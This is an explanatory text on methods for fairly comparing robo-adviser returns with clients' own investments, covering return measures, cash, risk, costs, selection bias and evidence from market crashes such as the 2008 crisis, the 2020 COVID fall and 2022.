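If a fund gains 20% in one year and loses 10% in the next, a dollar that stays in the fund for both years grows to 1.20 × 0.90 = $1.08, a return of 3.9% a year. This rate is the *time-weighted return*, which compounds the returns of successive periods and ignores how much money the client had invested in each.

A client who puts in $10,000 at the start and another $10,000 a year later ends with only $19,800. The *money-weighted return* is the constant yearly rate, r, that would turn those deposits into that final sum:

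10,000 × (1 + r)² + 10,000 × (1 + r) = 19,800

The client's money-weighted return is −0.7% a year, because the client had more money in the fund during the bad year. The time-weighted return measures how the investments performed, while the money-weighted return measures what the client's money earned. Both are legitimate, but an evaluator must use the same one for both the client and the robot. If the robot held the same fund, comparing its time-weighted return with the client's money-weighted return would make the robot appear 4.6 percentage points a year better.

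The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, publishes voluntary rules on how investment firms report their results. These rules, *GIPS Standards for Firms* (2019), require time-weighted returns unless the firm controls the deposits and withdrawals and the portfolio meets a further condition, such as having a fixed life. This makes sense for a manager who has no say in when clients invest. But a robo-adviser may influence that timing, for instance by setting up monthly deposits or discouraging panicked withdrawals, and only a money-weighted return would show the benefit.

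Researchers disagree about how much bad timing costs investors. According to Morningstar's *Are you sabotaging your ETF returns?*, the average dollar in US share funds earned 8.7% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the funds returned 9.9%. Morningstar attributes the 1.2-point gap to the timing of purchases and sales. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns*, put the cost of poor timing at only 0.10% a year. One of them, Riley (2026), says in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* that much of the gap may come from how Morningstar calculates it. A gap can also arise without a bad decision. For example, the client above may have made the second deposit when a bonus arrived.

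The Belgian study of shadow robots used a formula that approximates a money-weighted return for each month:

R = (V₁ − V₀ − P + S) / (V₀ + P)

V₀ and V₁ are the portfolio's values at the start and end of the month, P is total purchases, and S is total sales. The formula treats all purchases as made on the first day of the month and all sales as made on the last.

If a client holds €100 of shares that gain 10% over a month, and buys another €100 of them on the last day, the account ends the month at €210. The gain is €10, but the formula divides it by €200 and gives a return of 5%. A robot that held the same shares all month would score 10% and appear 5 percentage points better. If the shares had fallen by 10% instead, the formula would have given −5%, and the robot would have appeared 5 points worse.

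The formula therefore pulls investors' measured returns towards zero, most of all for those who trade most. The median investor in the study traded about €5,600 a month. An investor with a typical account of €7,500 would trade that much by selling €2,800 of one share and buying €2,800 of another. If every share gained 10% that month, the formula would give a return of 7.3%. The error makes the robot look better against the investor in rising months and worse in falling ones, so some of it probably cancels out over a decade. It also makes investors' portfolios look less volatile than they were, so it cannot explain why the robots took less risk.

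D'Hondt and colleagues checked their calculation on three examples of money entering and leaving an account, and judged it fairly robust. But share prices don't move in any of these examples, so the return is zero no matter when the money enters or leaves.

A better formula weights each purchase by the fraction of the month remaining. A purchase on the last day then adds nothing to the denominator, and the client's return in the first example is the correct 10%. The CFA Institute requires firms that don't calculate daily returns to use this kind of weighting for small deposits and withdrawals. For large ones, firms must value the portfolio on the day of the transaction and calculate the returns before and after it separately. The Belgian broker recorded the time of every trade, so the researchers could have used either method.

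### Cash

The Belgian robots' cash counted in their returns, but the investors' cash did not, because the broker's records omitted it.

A client with €100 in shares might fear a crash and sell €80 of them. If prices then fall by 30%, the client has €80 in cash and €14 in shares, a loss of 6%. But the records include only the shares, which fell from €20 to €14, a loss of 30%. A robot that made the same switch would also lose 6%, yet it would appear to have beaten the client by 24 percentage points. If prices instead rose by 30%, the robot would gain 6% and the client's recorded shares 30%, so the robot would appear to have done 24 points worse.

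Ignoring the client's cash makes a cautious robot look better than it should when markets fall and worse than it should when they rise. The problem is greatest for a client who sells everything before a crash. This client has no shares left from which to calculate a return, so the comparison omits what may have been their best decision.

The missing sums can be large. *Down or Out* (Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, 2007) used records of Swedish households' bank accounts as well as their investments. At the end of 2002, bank accounts and money market funds made up 41% of those households' financial wealth.

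An evaluator can include cash in both the robot's return and the client's, or exclude it from both. The CFA Institute requires firms to include cash in every return they report, even if someone else decides how to invest it. Excluding cash shows whether the robot chose better risky investments, but leaves out how much the client should have at risk, which is a preference-copying adviser's main decision. A fair comparison should therefore give both results.

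### Risk

Suppose that a client's own holdings have an average return of 7% and a volatility of 30%, while the robot's portfolio has an average return of 5% and a volatility of 12%. The return spread is −2 points, but the robot takes much less risk. The mean-variance formula converts both portfolios into certainty equivalents:

| Risk aversion γ | Own holdings | Robot | Robot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
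| 0 | 7.0% | 5.0% | −2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.6% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.3% | +1.8 |
| 3 | −6.5% | 2.8% | +9.3 |
| 6 | −20.0% | 0.7% | +20.7 |

The robo-adviser's lower return leaves a client worse off only if the client's risk aversion (γ) is below about 0.53. Almost every client is more cautious than that, and so is better off with the robo-adviser.

However, these figures treat the account as the client's entire savings. If the account holds a fraction s of the savings, and the rest is in a safe account either way, the robot's advantage as a share of all savings is

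s × (−2%) + (γ/2) × s² × (0.30² − 0.12²)

For a client with γ = 3 who has only a tenth of their savings in the account, this comes to −0.09%. The robot's lower return now outweighs its lower risk, because the penalty for variance shrinks with the square of s. This client gains from the robot only if the account holds more than about 18% of their savings. An evaluator who cannot see a client's other savings may therefore get the sign of the gain wrong, even with perfect data on the account.

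Since the answer depends on γ, an evaluator should show it for several values instead of relying on the adviser's estimate. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), which compares investment models, gives certainty equivalents for γ values of 1, 2 and 5. It first scales both portfolios to 10% volatility, because some of the unscaled portfolios could lose more than their entire value in a month. In a test of a robo-adviser, the same scaling would hide whether the adviser chose the right amount of risk. With a safe rate of 3%, it would reduce the robot's advantage in the table to 0.3 points at every value of γ.

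Certainty equivalents can also cover several periods. Lambrecht and colleagues prove that, for people who would risk the same fraction of their wealth however rich they were, an evaluator can multiply the certainty equivalents of successive periods to get one for the whole span, even if the person invested badly. If a client's portfolio is worth a guaranteed 3% a year and the best available one is worth 4%, the client loses the equivalent of $13.60 over ten years for every $100 invested at the start.

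All these calculations require an average return, which is very hard to estimate from past data. The median share that Swedish households held had a volatility of 55% a year and about eight years of price history, so the standard error of its average annual return was 19 percentage points. Calvet and colleagues therefore inferred expected returns from a standard model instead of using past averages. In that model, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the world market.

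A client's return spread has the same problem. If the spread has a volatility of 20 percentage points a year, an evaluator would need about 400 years of data to distinguish an average lead of two points from luck. Adding more clients helps only partly, since they all invest in the same markets.

### Return loss

Calvet and colleagues measure the cost of poor diversification by the *return loss*. This is the extra return that a household could expect if it held a mix of an index fund and cash with the same volatility as its own portfolio:

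Return loss = w × (S × σ − μ)

Here w is the fraction of the portfolio in risky assets, σ is the volatility of those assets, μ is their expected return above the safe rate, and S is the index fund's Sharpe ratio.

With the market figures used so far, the index fund has a Sharpe ratio of 0.31. In the example where volatility is 30% for the client's own holdings and 12% for the robot's portfolio, the return loss is 5.4 points a year for the client's holdings and 1.8 points for the robot's portfolio. The robot is therefore 3.6 points better by this measure, even though its raw return is 2 points lower.

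The return loss does not depend on γ, so an adviser can't improve its score by choosing a convenient estimate of γ. But it also doesn't show whether a volatility of 30% was too much risk for the client, and a client could reach that volatility with the index fund only by borrowing. For a client who can't borrow, a more realistic measure is the risk needed to earn the same expected return. A mix of the index fund and cash could match the expected return on the client's own holdings with a volatility of only 12.8%.

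The result also depends heavily on the choice of index. The table gives yearly return losses for Swedish households that owned shares or risky funds:

| Index | Median, including cash | Worst 5% of households, including cash | Median, risky assets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| World shares, protected against currency changes | 1.17% | 5.04% or more | 2.92% |
| World shares, unprotected | 0.30% | 2.65% or more | 0.87% |
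| Swedish shares | −0.11% | 1.17% or more | −0.39% |

The typical household did slightly better than the Swedish index but worse than the world index, both with and without protection against currency changes. No household could beat the protected world index, because expected returns were calculated on the assumption that it is the best portfolio available. The unprotected index is a fairer standard, since none of the ten most popular funds in Sweden offered currency protection.

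In dollars, the median household's return loss against the protected index was only $131 a year, but one in ten households lost at least $1,190.

### Costs, dividends and tax

Trading costs alone can reverse a comparison. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a US broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year after trading costs, while the market returned 17.9%. Before those costs, the average household earned 18.7%, more than the market. In their sample, buying and later selling a share cost about 4% of its value for trades of more than $1,000, far more than most investors pay now.

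D'Hondt and colleagues left trading costs out of their comparison. They argue that this understates the robots' advantage, because robots that trade once a quarter trade less than their investors. But the robots may not trade less, since a robot that adjusts ten holdings every quarter makes ten trades, while the median investor made about six, or two a month.

The adviser's fee and the fees of the funds it buys also reduce the spread. If the adviser's investments earn 6% before fees and the client's own shares earn 5.5%, an advisory fee of 0.25% and fund fees of 0.10% reduce the spread from 0.5 to 0.15 percentage points.

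Both returns should include dividends, as the CFA Institute requires, but the Belgian formula leaves them out. This has little effect on the spread if the evaluator also leaves them out of the robot's return and the robot and the client own similar shares. But if the client's shares pay 4% a year in dividends and the robot's pay 1%, leaving dividends out of both returns adds 3 percentage points a year to the spread.

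Tax matters most when a client switches. Someone who sells $40,000 of old holdings, of which $15,000 is profit, owes $3,000 at a tax rate of 20%. If the robo-adviser then earns one point a year more on the remaining $37,000, the client needs about eight years to recover the tax. But a client who would have sold in ten years anyway has only paid the tax early, and loses what the $3,000 would have earned in that time, about $1,030 at 3% a year.

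### From one client to many

The median of the clients' spreads is not the same as the difference between the median returns:

| Client | Own holdings | Robot | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | +3 |
| B | 5% | 3% | −2 |
| C | 9% | 12% | +3 |
| Median | 5% | 4% | +3 |

The median client gained 3 points from the robot, yet the median robot return is a point lower than the median client return. (With averages, the two methods give the same answer.)

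The difference appears in the Belgian results too. The robot that the researchers compared with index funds had a median spread of 2.96 points. But the median robot was only 2.32 points ahead of the median investor when both were measured against the S&P 500 fund, and 2.56 points ahead when both were measured against the Belgian fund.

Linking medians over time can mislead even more. If three investors each lose 30% in a different year and gain 5% in the other two, each has lost 23% after three years. But the median return is 5% every year, so a chart of linked medians would show a 16% gain. D'Hondt and colleagues include a chart of this kind and warn that its lines do not follow any particular investor or robot.

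An average can weight each client equally or each dollar equally. If nine clients with $10,000 each gain 3 points from the robo-adviser and one client with $1 million loses 2, the average is a gain of 2.5 points with clients weighted equally but a loss of 1.6 points with dollars weighted equally. The first figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to join. The CFA Institute requires firms to weight returns by the size of each portfolio and recommends that they also report an equally weighted figure.

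A single figure also hides how much results vary between clients. One robot might give every client an extra point a year, while another gives half its clients 12 points more and the other half 10 points less. Both have an average spread of one point, but a client of the second robot is as likely to do worse than with their own holdings as to do better. The evaluator should therefore report the quartiles and the proportion of clients who did worse.

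Expressing spreads as yearly rates makes results look more varied than they are when return histories are short. The Belgian study did this for investors with as few as four months of returns. An investor who trailed the robot by 5 percentage points over four months would appear to trail it by about 15 points a year. The CFA Institute forbids firms to convert returns for less than a year into yearly rates.

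### What to compare the robot with

Suppose that a robot returns 6% in a year after all costs. Depending on the comparison, the same result could look good or bad:

| Comparison | Return | Spread | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old holdings, left alone | 4.0% | +2.0 | Is the new portfolio better than the one it replaced? |
| What the client would have held without the robot | 4.5% | +1.5 | Did the adviser help? |
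| Index fund and cash with the same volatility | 6.5% | −0.5 | Would a simple, cheap fund have done better? |
| Human adviser, after fees | 5.5% | +0.5 | Is the software better value than a person? |
| Savings account | 2.0% | +4.0 | Did investing pay at all? |

The second comparison matters most to the client, but nobody can observe what the client would have held. The old holdings are a reasonable substitute if the client rarely trades, but they leave out the mistakes and improvements an active investor would have made.

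Comparing the client's returns before and after joining is a worse measure, because the market may have changed. A client who earned 2% in the year before joining and 9% in the year after has gained nothing from the robo-adviser if the old holdings would also have earned 9% in the second year.

Any index fund used for comparison should be one that the client could have bought. Morningstar's *Active/Passive Barometer* (2026) compares actively managed funds with the results of real index funds after fees, because an index has no costs. The evaluator should also choose the fund in advance, because the choice can change the result. The typical Belgian robo-adviser beat one index fund and trailed another.

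A comparison with a human adviser has to allow for differences between the robo-adviser's clients and the human adviser's, and for services such as help with tax or inheritance. A comparison with a savings account suits people who had never invested, but almost any risky portfolio will beat a savings account in a good year, so certainty equivalents are particularly important in this comparison.

*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates a client with known preferences and measures the average squared difference between the weekly returns of the robo-adviser's portfolio and those of the portfolio that the client's true preferences imply. The difference generally shrinks as the client answers more questions. This is a good test of how accurately the robo-adviser copies the client's preferences, but it can't show whether the client gained, because it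 leaves out the client's own holdings and counts both higher and lower returns as errors.

### Clients who choose to join

People who sign up for a robo-adviser may differ from people who don't, perhaps because they have just decided to take their finances seriously. If clients earn 7%, non-clients earn 4%, and the clients would have earned 6% on their own, the robo-adviser has added one percentage point, not three.

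Bad luck can produce a similar error. Someone whose investments normally return 5% a year may join after losing 5% in one year. If the robo-adviser then also returns 5%, comparing the two years shows a 10-percentage-point improvement that would have happened anyway.

Lambrecht and colleagues describe two ways studies of real clients have dealt with this. Bianchi and Brière compared the French savers who joined with "robo-curious" employees, who had shown interest in the service but not signed up. These employees are a better comparison than people who never looked at it, although they must have had some reason for not joining. Reher and Sokolinski (2024) used a bank's decision to lower the minimum balance for its robo-adviser, which let in people who had previously had too little money. Their method does not depend on what made one person keener than another, but it mainly shows the effect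 on people with balances near the minimum.

The most reliable method is to decide at random who gets advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, randomly assigned people to four groups. Before anyone received advice, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in their portfolios or personal characteristics. Any later difference larger than chance would produce therefore probably came from the advice.

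Random assignment works only if the evaluator compares the groups as they were assigned. Suppose that people offered a robot earn 5.0% on average, people not offered one earn 4.4%, and half of those offered it use it. The offer raised average returns by 0.6 points. If it made no difference to the returns of those who ignored it, the robot raised users' returns by an average of 1.2 points. Comparing users with people who turned the offer down would bring back selection bias, because both groups chose whether to use the robot.

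### What a fair comparison should report

The CFA Institute's rules are a good starting point. A firm must show at least five years of annual returns if it has them, building up to ten, alongside a suitable benchmark. It must also report how much results varied between accounts and the three-year volatility of both the portfolios and the benchmark. Closed accounts stay in the record up to their last full period under the firm's management, so a firm can't improve its history by dropping unhappy clients. The rules also forbid joining simulated past results to real ones.

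These rules compare a firm with a benchmark and not with what its clients held before. A fair test of a robo-adviser needs some further figures:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Returns | The robot and the client's own holdings over the same dates, year by year, both time-weighted and money-weighted |
| Cash | Results with and without cash on both sides, and the account's share of the client's total savings |
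| Costs | Returns before and after fees, trading costs and tax, including tax on selling the old holdings |
| Risk | The volatility of both portfolios, and the difference in certainty equivalents for several values of γ |
| Diversification | The return loss of both portfolios against an index fund chosen in advance |
| Range of results | The median spread, the quartiles and the proportion of clients who did worse, with averages per client and per dollar |
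| Clients included | The number who joined and left, with leavers' results up to their departure |
| Comparison group | How the evaluator chose it, and how its members differed from the robot's clients before they joined |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error that allows for all clients having invested in the same markets |
| Type of evidence | Whether each return is real or simulated |

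## How market downturns change the comparison

Over the nine years of the Belgian study, the median return spread was 3.37 percentage points a year in the robots' favour. This lead came from the 2008 financial crisis. When D'Hondt and colleagues split the results into three periods, the typical robot earned less than the typical investor in two of them.

### The Belgian results by period

The crisis period runs from December 2007 to June 2009, the official dates of the American recession. The table gives yearly returns, in per cent, for the investors and for the machine-learning robot that traded quarterly:

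| Period | Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Investors | −4.70 | 9.26 | 20.98 |
| | Robots | −2.00 | 4.17 | 10.70 |
| During the crisis | Investors | −45.87 | −29.04 | −3.59 |
| | Robots | −13.81 | 0.00 | 23.81 |
| After the crisis | Investors | −6.47 | 5.64 | 15.30 |
| | Robots | −1.76 | 2.05 | 8.42 |

(The paper dates the start of the last period to July 2008, apparently a misprint for July 2009.)

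In ordinary markets, the median investor earned more than twice as much as the median robot. The robots' results varied about half as much as the investors', so the worst-performing robots lost less than the worst-performing investors, but the best robots gained much less than the best investors.

The crisis reversed this. A return of −29.04% a year over 19 months is a total loss of about 42%, while the median robot lost nothing. The true gap was probably smaller, because the broker's records omit any cash the investors held.

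A quarter of the robots gained at least 23.81% a year during the crisis, more than they could have earned from cash alone. Some may have held the fund that rises when French shares fall. Others may have had only a few good months, which give a very high return when converted to a yearly rate.

The comparison with index funds follows a similar pattern. These are median spreads in percentage points a year, for the version of the robot with a different estimate of risk:

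| Period | Investor minus S&P 500 fund | Robot minus S&P 500 fund | Investor minus Belgian fund | Robot minus Belgian fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | −2.22 | −7.20 | −9.57 | −14.58 |
| During the crisis | −8.78 | 18.32 | 21.24 | 48.31 |
| After the crisis | −11.37 | −14.97 | −1.48 | −4.82 |

Before the crisis, more than three-quarters of the robots trailed both funds. During the crisis, about three-quarters beat the Belgian fund by at least 25.60 points a year, and about three-quarters either beat the American fund or trailed it by no more than 1.75 points a year. After the crisis, the median robot trailed the American fund by almost 15 points a year, so it missed much of the recovery.

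### Why the robots moved to cash

Early in the study, the robots' forecasts were negative for 20% to 30% of the shares. In 2008 that proportion rose above 50%, and it peaked at about 60%. Because the robots could not sell short, they usually left out any share with a negative forecast. If every share on an investor's list had a negative forecast, the robot held only cash.

For this to happen to so many robots, the forecasts must have turned negative together. If each share had an independent 60% chance of a negative forecast, all three forecasts on a list would be negative only 22% of the time. But all the models used the same economic indicators. In the ten-year samples ending in 2006, 2007 and 2008, the most influential indicator in the elastic-net models was the extra yield on risky corporate bonds, which rises when lenders fear defaults.

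This was market timing based on forecasts. It did not reflect clients' risk preferences, because every robot had a γ of one. Using each client's own γ would not have changed much, because the portfolio rule recommends no shares to anyone, whatever their risk tolerance, when the expected premium is negative.

A preference-copying adviser without such forecasts would instead have kept a client with γ = 4 at 49% in shares, given the market figures used earlier. If shares then fell by 42%, the client would have lost about 20%. An adviser that detected volatility doubling to 32% would have cut the holding to 12%, but only after the turbulence had begun. In the model that Capponi and colleagues use to argue for steadying a frightened client, the premium on shares is higher in a contraction, the opposite of what the Belgian forecasts implied.

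The advantage of machine-learning forecasts seems to have come almost entirely from the crisis. Before then, the robot that used them performed much like the one that used average past returns.

### How much depends on one crash

A rough calculation shows how far the robots' overall lead depends on the crisis. The returns cover 58 months before the crisis, 19 months during it and 33 months after it. The median robot was 5.09 points a year behind the median investor in the first period, 29.04 ahead in the second and 3.59 behind in the third. Weighting each difference by its number of months gives

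(58 × −5.09 + 19 × 29.04 + 33 × −3.59) / 110 = +1.3 points a year

Without the crisis, the average over the other 91 months is −4.5 points a year. If crisis months make up a fraction f of the sample, the robot breaks even when

29.04 × f = 4.55 × (1 − f)

which gives f = 13.5%. In the Belgian data the fraction was 17%. Another two and a half years of ordinary markets would have erased the lead.

This is only an illustration, because medians can't be added and subtracted as means can, and the result of 1.3 points differs from the true median spread of 3.37. Compounding the medians instead of averaging them gives the robot a lead of 2.4 points and lowers the break-even fraction to 11%. In the paper's chart of linked medians, the median investor's money grows 2.3-fold by 2007, whereas a return of 9.26% a year for 58 months would have multiplied it by only 1.5.

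All these versions still depend on how often crashes occur. Those 19 months made up about 8% of the 20 years from 2003 to 2022, well below either break-even point. Such a robot would therefore have needed to do well in the smaller falls of 2020 and 2022 too.

### Lower risk, better timing or less selling

An adviser can reduce a client's losses by holding fewer shares all the time, by selling before a fall, or by keeping the client from selling after one. Suppose that shares lose 30% in one year and gain 20% in the next, and that cash pays nothing:

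| Portfolio | Shares during the fall | Shares during the recovery | Average yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client who sells after the fall | 60% | 20% | −7% |
| Fixed mix, same average holding | 40% | 40% | −2% |
| Fixed mix, fewer shares | 20% | 20% | −1% |
| Robot that sells early and buys back | 20% | 60% | +3% |

Staying put adds 5 points a year to the client's result, and halving the fixed holding adds one more point. Good timing adds 5 points to the result of the 40% mix.

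The same split works for any number of periods. If w is the fraction in shares and R the return on shares above cash, a portfolio's average return above cash is w̄ × R̄ + Cov(w, R), where the bars mean averages. The covariance is positive if the portfolio tends to hold more shares in good periods. Subtracting the client's return from the robot's gives

Robot's lead = (w̄_robot − w̄_client) × R̄ + Cov_robot − Cov_client

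The term in R̄ is the effect of taking more or less risk. Cov_robot measures the robot's timing, and subtracting Cov_client credits the robot with any bad timing that the client avoided. (A difference in which shares each side holds would add a further term.)

The Belgian figures allow only a guess at how much of the robots' lead in the crisis came from lower risk and how much from timing. In ordinary periods, the median robot earned 36% to 45% of what the median investor earned. If it had taken that proportion of the investor's risk throughout, it would have lost 10% to 13% a year in the crisis. Lower risk would then account for 16 to 19 points of the 29-point lead, and timing for the rest. This assumes that the robots earned less in ordinary periods because they took less risk, not because they chose worse shares.

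### The COVID-19 crash of 2020

The S&P 500 fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020. A robo-adviser on the Belgian schedule would have chosen a portfolio at the end of December and could not have sold until the end of March, after the low, so even good forecasts in February would not have helped it avoid the fall.

Some commercial robo-advisers reacted faster. *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) studied an online investment platform whose clients could choose funds themselves, use a robo-adviser, or do both. The study matched robo-adviser clients with other investors who had similar characteristics and portfolios before the crash, then compared the two groups' returns after the crash began. The robo-adviser's clients lost significantly less.

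According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024), the platform was in Taiwan and the comparison covered the four weeks before and after 24 February. On an average portfolio of $43,208, a client with the robo-adviser lost $1,599 less than one without it, or 3.7% of the portfolio. Younger and less experienced clients benefited more because they had let the robo-adviser manage more of their money.

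Matching may leave some selection bias. But Liu and colleagues found that the advantage came from the money the robo-adviser managed, not the money the same clients managed themselves, which makes it more likely that the software was responsible.

The gain came at least partly from cutting risk as the market fell. The robo-adviser moved into safer funds, while the other investors traded about as often but did not reduce their risk. They lost more for that reason, so less selling by clients cannot explain the result. Yang, by contrast, recommends robo-advisers to amateurs who are likely to panic.

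The four weeks from 24 February ended on 23 March, the day the American market reached its low. An adviser that has cut risk looks best when judged on that day. However, the Minnesota Star Tribune reports that the clients kept their advantage in the upturn that followed. In normal markets, the two groups earned similar returns.

American robo-advisers, which mostly keep to a fixed mix, showed no such advantage. The Wealth Advisor's *Robos Underperformed The COVID Crash, So What Good Are They?* cites data on 60 automated portfolios, which trailed a simple allocation by about 0.8 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020. Advisor Perspectives' *Robos Fail Their First Big Test* (2020) reports that only 20.9% beat a passive benchmark after costs. Both are trade publications for human advisers, who compete with robo-advisers. Neither article compared the portfolios with what clients would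 otherwise have held.

Delegation may also affect whether people sell in a downturn. Blanchett, Finke and Reuter (2020), in *Portfolio Delegation and 401(k) Plan Participant Responses to COVID-19*, examined 617,376 American workers in 531 retirement plans. Some had delegated their investments to a robo-advised account or to a target-date fund, which gives everyone of a similar age the same mix. In the first quarter of 2020, 2.0% of these savers changed their portfolios, compared with 16.6% of the others. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, salary and other characteristics.

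Much of this was probably inertia. Two-thirds of the people with robo-advised accounts had never chosen them, because their employer's plan had enrolled them by default. However, those who had chosen such an account also made fewer changes than savers in target-date funds, so inertia may not be the whole explanation. (Blanchett worked for a company that sells these accounts.)

Trading less did not visibly improve returns. Blanchett and colleagues found no evidence that savers who changed their portfolios did worse that quarter, and InvestmentNews' *401(k) trading didn't hurt returns for participants in Q1* notes that the delegated and self-directed groups had similar losses. But the data stop on 31 March, about a week after the market's low, so they don't include the later gains missed by anyone who sold in March and stayed out of the recovery.

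Delegation also protects clients less when they have to approve each trade. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) found that French savers were less likely to follow their robo-adviser's recommendations when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020.

### When shares and bonds fell together

In 2022 rising interest rates hurt shares and bonds at the same time. The S&P 500 lost 18.13% and a broad index of American bonds lost 13.01%. A 60/40 index lost 15.3%, its worst year since 2008, when it lost 22.59%, according to Morningstar's *So, Just How Bad Was 2022 For US Investors?*

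A preference-copying adviser usually protects a cautious client by replacing shares with bonds. With those two indexes, that made little difference:

| Portfolio | Loss in 2022 |
|---|---|
| 90% shares, 10% bonds | 17.6% |
| 60% shares, 40% bonds | 16.1% |
| 40% shares, 60% bonds | 15.1% |
| 49% shares, 51% cash | 8.9%, before interest |

A client with 40% in shares lost almost as much as one with 90%. The portfolio rule assumes that money outside shares is safe, so an adviser could have estimated the cautious client's risk aversion (γ) perfectly and still exposed that client to an unexpectedly large loss.

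The best data on robo-advisers in 2022 come from real accounts opened by Condor Capital, itself a wealth manager. Its *3Q22 Robo Report* (2023) compared 58 accounts at 33 providers with benchmarks that had a similar mix of assets. In the first nine months of 2022, the average account trailed its benchmark by 0.13 percentage points, so automation itself made little difference to returns.

Some accounts did much better, for reasons unrelated to their clients' preferences. A Wealthfront account opened in 2016 beat its benchmark by 4.61 points over those nine months because it held an energy fund that gained 34.85% while Russia's war in Ukraine pushed up fuel prices. Wealthfront had already dropped that fund from its newer portfolios, so a client who joined later with the same risk score missed the gain.

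An account at Zacks Advantage lost 6.52% on its bonds, about half the average loss of 13.08%. Its bonds had a duration of 3.55 years, compared with an average of 5.77. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when yields rise by one percentage point.

Holding cash helped Schwab's robo-adviser in 2022. Its moderate portfolio kept about 10% in cash and lost 12% that year, according to InvestmentNews' *Controversial cash allocations in Schwab's robo protected clients in 2022* (2023). Replacing a tenth of a 60/40 portfolio with cash would have reduced its loss by about 1.6 percentage points, so cash explains only part of why Schwab's portfolio lost less than a 60/40 portfolio. Schwab had held similar amounts of cash for more than six years, so it was not timing the market. The same cash would have lowered the portfolio's returns in years when markets rose.

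None of these figures shows that robo-advisers kept their clients invested. Use of robo-advisers fell by 15% among Americans with incomes above $100,000 and by 23.8% among those with more than $500,000 in assets, according to research cited in InvestmentNews' *Robo-advisers struggling to retain investors in 2022, research finds*. An account that Condor Capital opens for research stays invested when real clients might panic or leave, so its return can be better than theirs.

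### The fall and rebound of April 2025

In early April 2025, announcements of new American tariffs sent share prices down sharply. By the end of June, global shares had risen more than 20% from their lows to a record high, according to Cambridge Associates' *Market Matters* (2025).

In *Staying the course wins again*, the fund company Vanguard calculated the cost of moving a balanced portfolio to cash on 8 April. An investor who returned a week later would have ended about 5% behind one who stayed invested, and an investor still in cash on 24 June would have been almost 10% behind. Vanguard chose a date close to the market's bottom, so these are nearly the worst results a seller could have had.

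It is unclear how many people would have sold without an adviser. Adamczyk (2025) reports in *Retail investors are buying the dip* that activity on investment platforms surged as private investors bought shares while prices fell. If a robo-adviser's clients would also have bought, keeping them at a fixed mix did not save them any money.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of robo-adviser clients with similar investors for this episode. The available results for the portfolios mostly reflect which markets did well. In the first quarter, when the S&P 500 fell 4.3%, shares in other developed countries beat American ones, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 best worst robo advisors q1 2025* (2025). By the autumn, the leaders were portfolios with large holdings of big, fast-growing American companies (ThinkAdvisor's *10 top performing robo advisors q3 2025* (2025)). Those kinds of shares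 had done especially badly in 2022, so a client who picked a robo-adviser for its record in the 2022 downturn could easily have chosen one that lagged in this recovery.

### Testing across a whole cycle

The result of a test can depend on when it ends. Suppose a client and a robot each start with $60 in shares and $40 in cash. Shares fall 20%, then another 17.5%, for a total drop of 34%, and later return to their original price. The client does nothing. The robot cuts its shares to 20% of the portfolio after the first drop and doesn't buy them back.

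| Test ends | Client | Robot | Robot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first drop | $88.00 | $88.00 | 0 |
| At the bottom | $79.60 | $84.92 | +$5.32 |
| After the full recovery | $100.00 | $92.40 | −$7.60 |

A fair test should therefore run at least from one market peak until prices return to that level, and preferably through several such cycles. Advisor Perspectives also argues that robo-advisers can be judged fairly only over a full market cycle, although it declared them a failure after a single bad quarter.

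Condor Capital's *4Q22 Robo Report and Winter 2023 Robo Ranking* (2023) comes closer to such a test. It covers 2020 to 2022, including the COVID-19 crash, the recovery and the 2022 decline. Of 15 robo-advisers, eight beat their benchmarks after fees and seven trailed. The results ranged from 1.95 percentage points a year ahead to 1.64 behind, with a median of 0.04 ahead. Over most of a market cycle, the typical robo-adviser therefore earned roughly what its mix of assets would have earned. The benchmarks don't measure what clients would have earned by investing on their own.

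The evaluator should also report results separately for the rise, the fall and the recovery, using dates fixed in advance. A single average lets one crash outweigh many ordinary years, as happened in the Belgian study. That study also tested the forecasts against only one crash, so evidence that they work would have to come from other crashes.

An evaluator can separate the effect of the robo-adviser's timing from the effect of lower risk by comparing it with a fixed mix that has the same average holding of shares. Measuring the effect on clients' behaviour requires records of their actual deposits, withdrawals and departures. Boulu-Reshef and Jones's *Good old lockdown* uses such records for 15,191 clients of a French robo-adviser during the pandemic. It separates one-off deposits, which reflect immediate reactions to events, from scheduled monthly ones, which reflect longer-term plans.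 Following such clients until the market has recovered would show whether those who sold or stopped investing came back in time to benefit from the recovery.

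## An experiment with advice calibrated to each person

Brokerage records rarely show how cautious a client is and never show what the client would have done without an adviser. An experiment can provide both kinds of information. Lambrecht and colleagues built an artificial market, estimated each participant's risk aversion, γ, and randomly chose which participants would have an adviser that used the estimate.

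### The design

In May 2022 they recruited 1,000 people in Britain through the online platform Prolific. Each person chose one of five lotteries and received what it paid. All but the safe one had two equally likely payouts. The researchers turned that single choice into a γ, and γ into a recommended holding of cash:

| Lottery | Payouts | γ | Cash, weeks 1–3 | Cash, weeks 4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
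| 1 | 95p for certain | 3 | 98% | 93% |
| 2 | 80p or £1.13 | 2 | 97% | 89% |
| 3 | 70p or £1.30 | 0.8 | 92% | 76% |
| 4 | 40p or £1.80 | 0.2 | 66% | 19% |
| 5 | 5p or £2.08 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Of the 1,000 participants, 742 went on to the market, where they started with £50 and could change their investments once a week for ten weeks. At the end, the researchers picked 100 at random and paid each the value of their portfolio.

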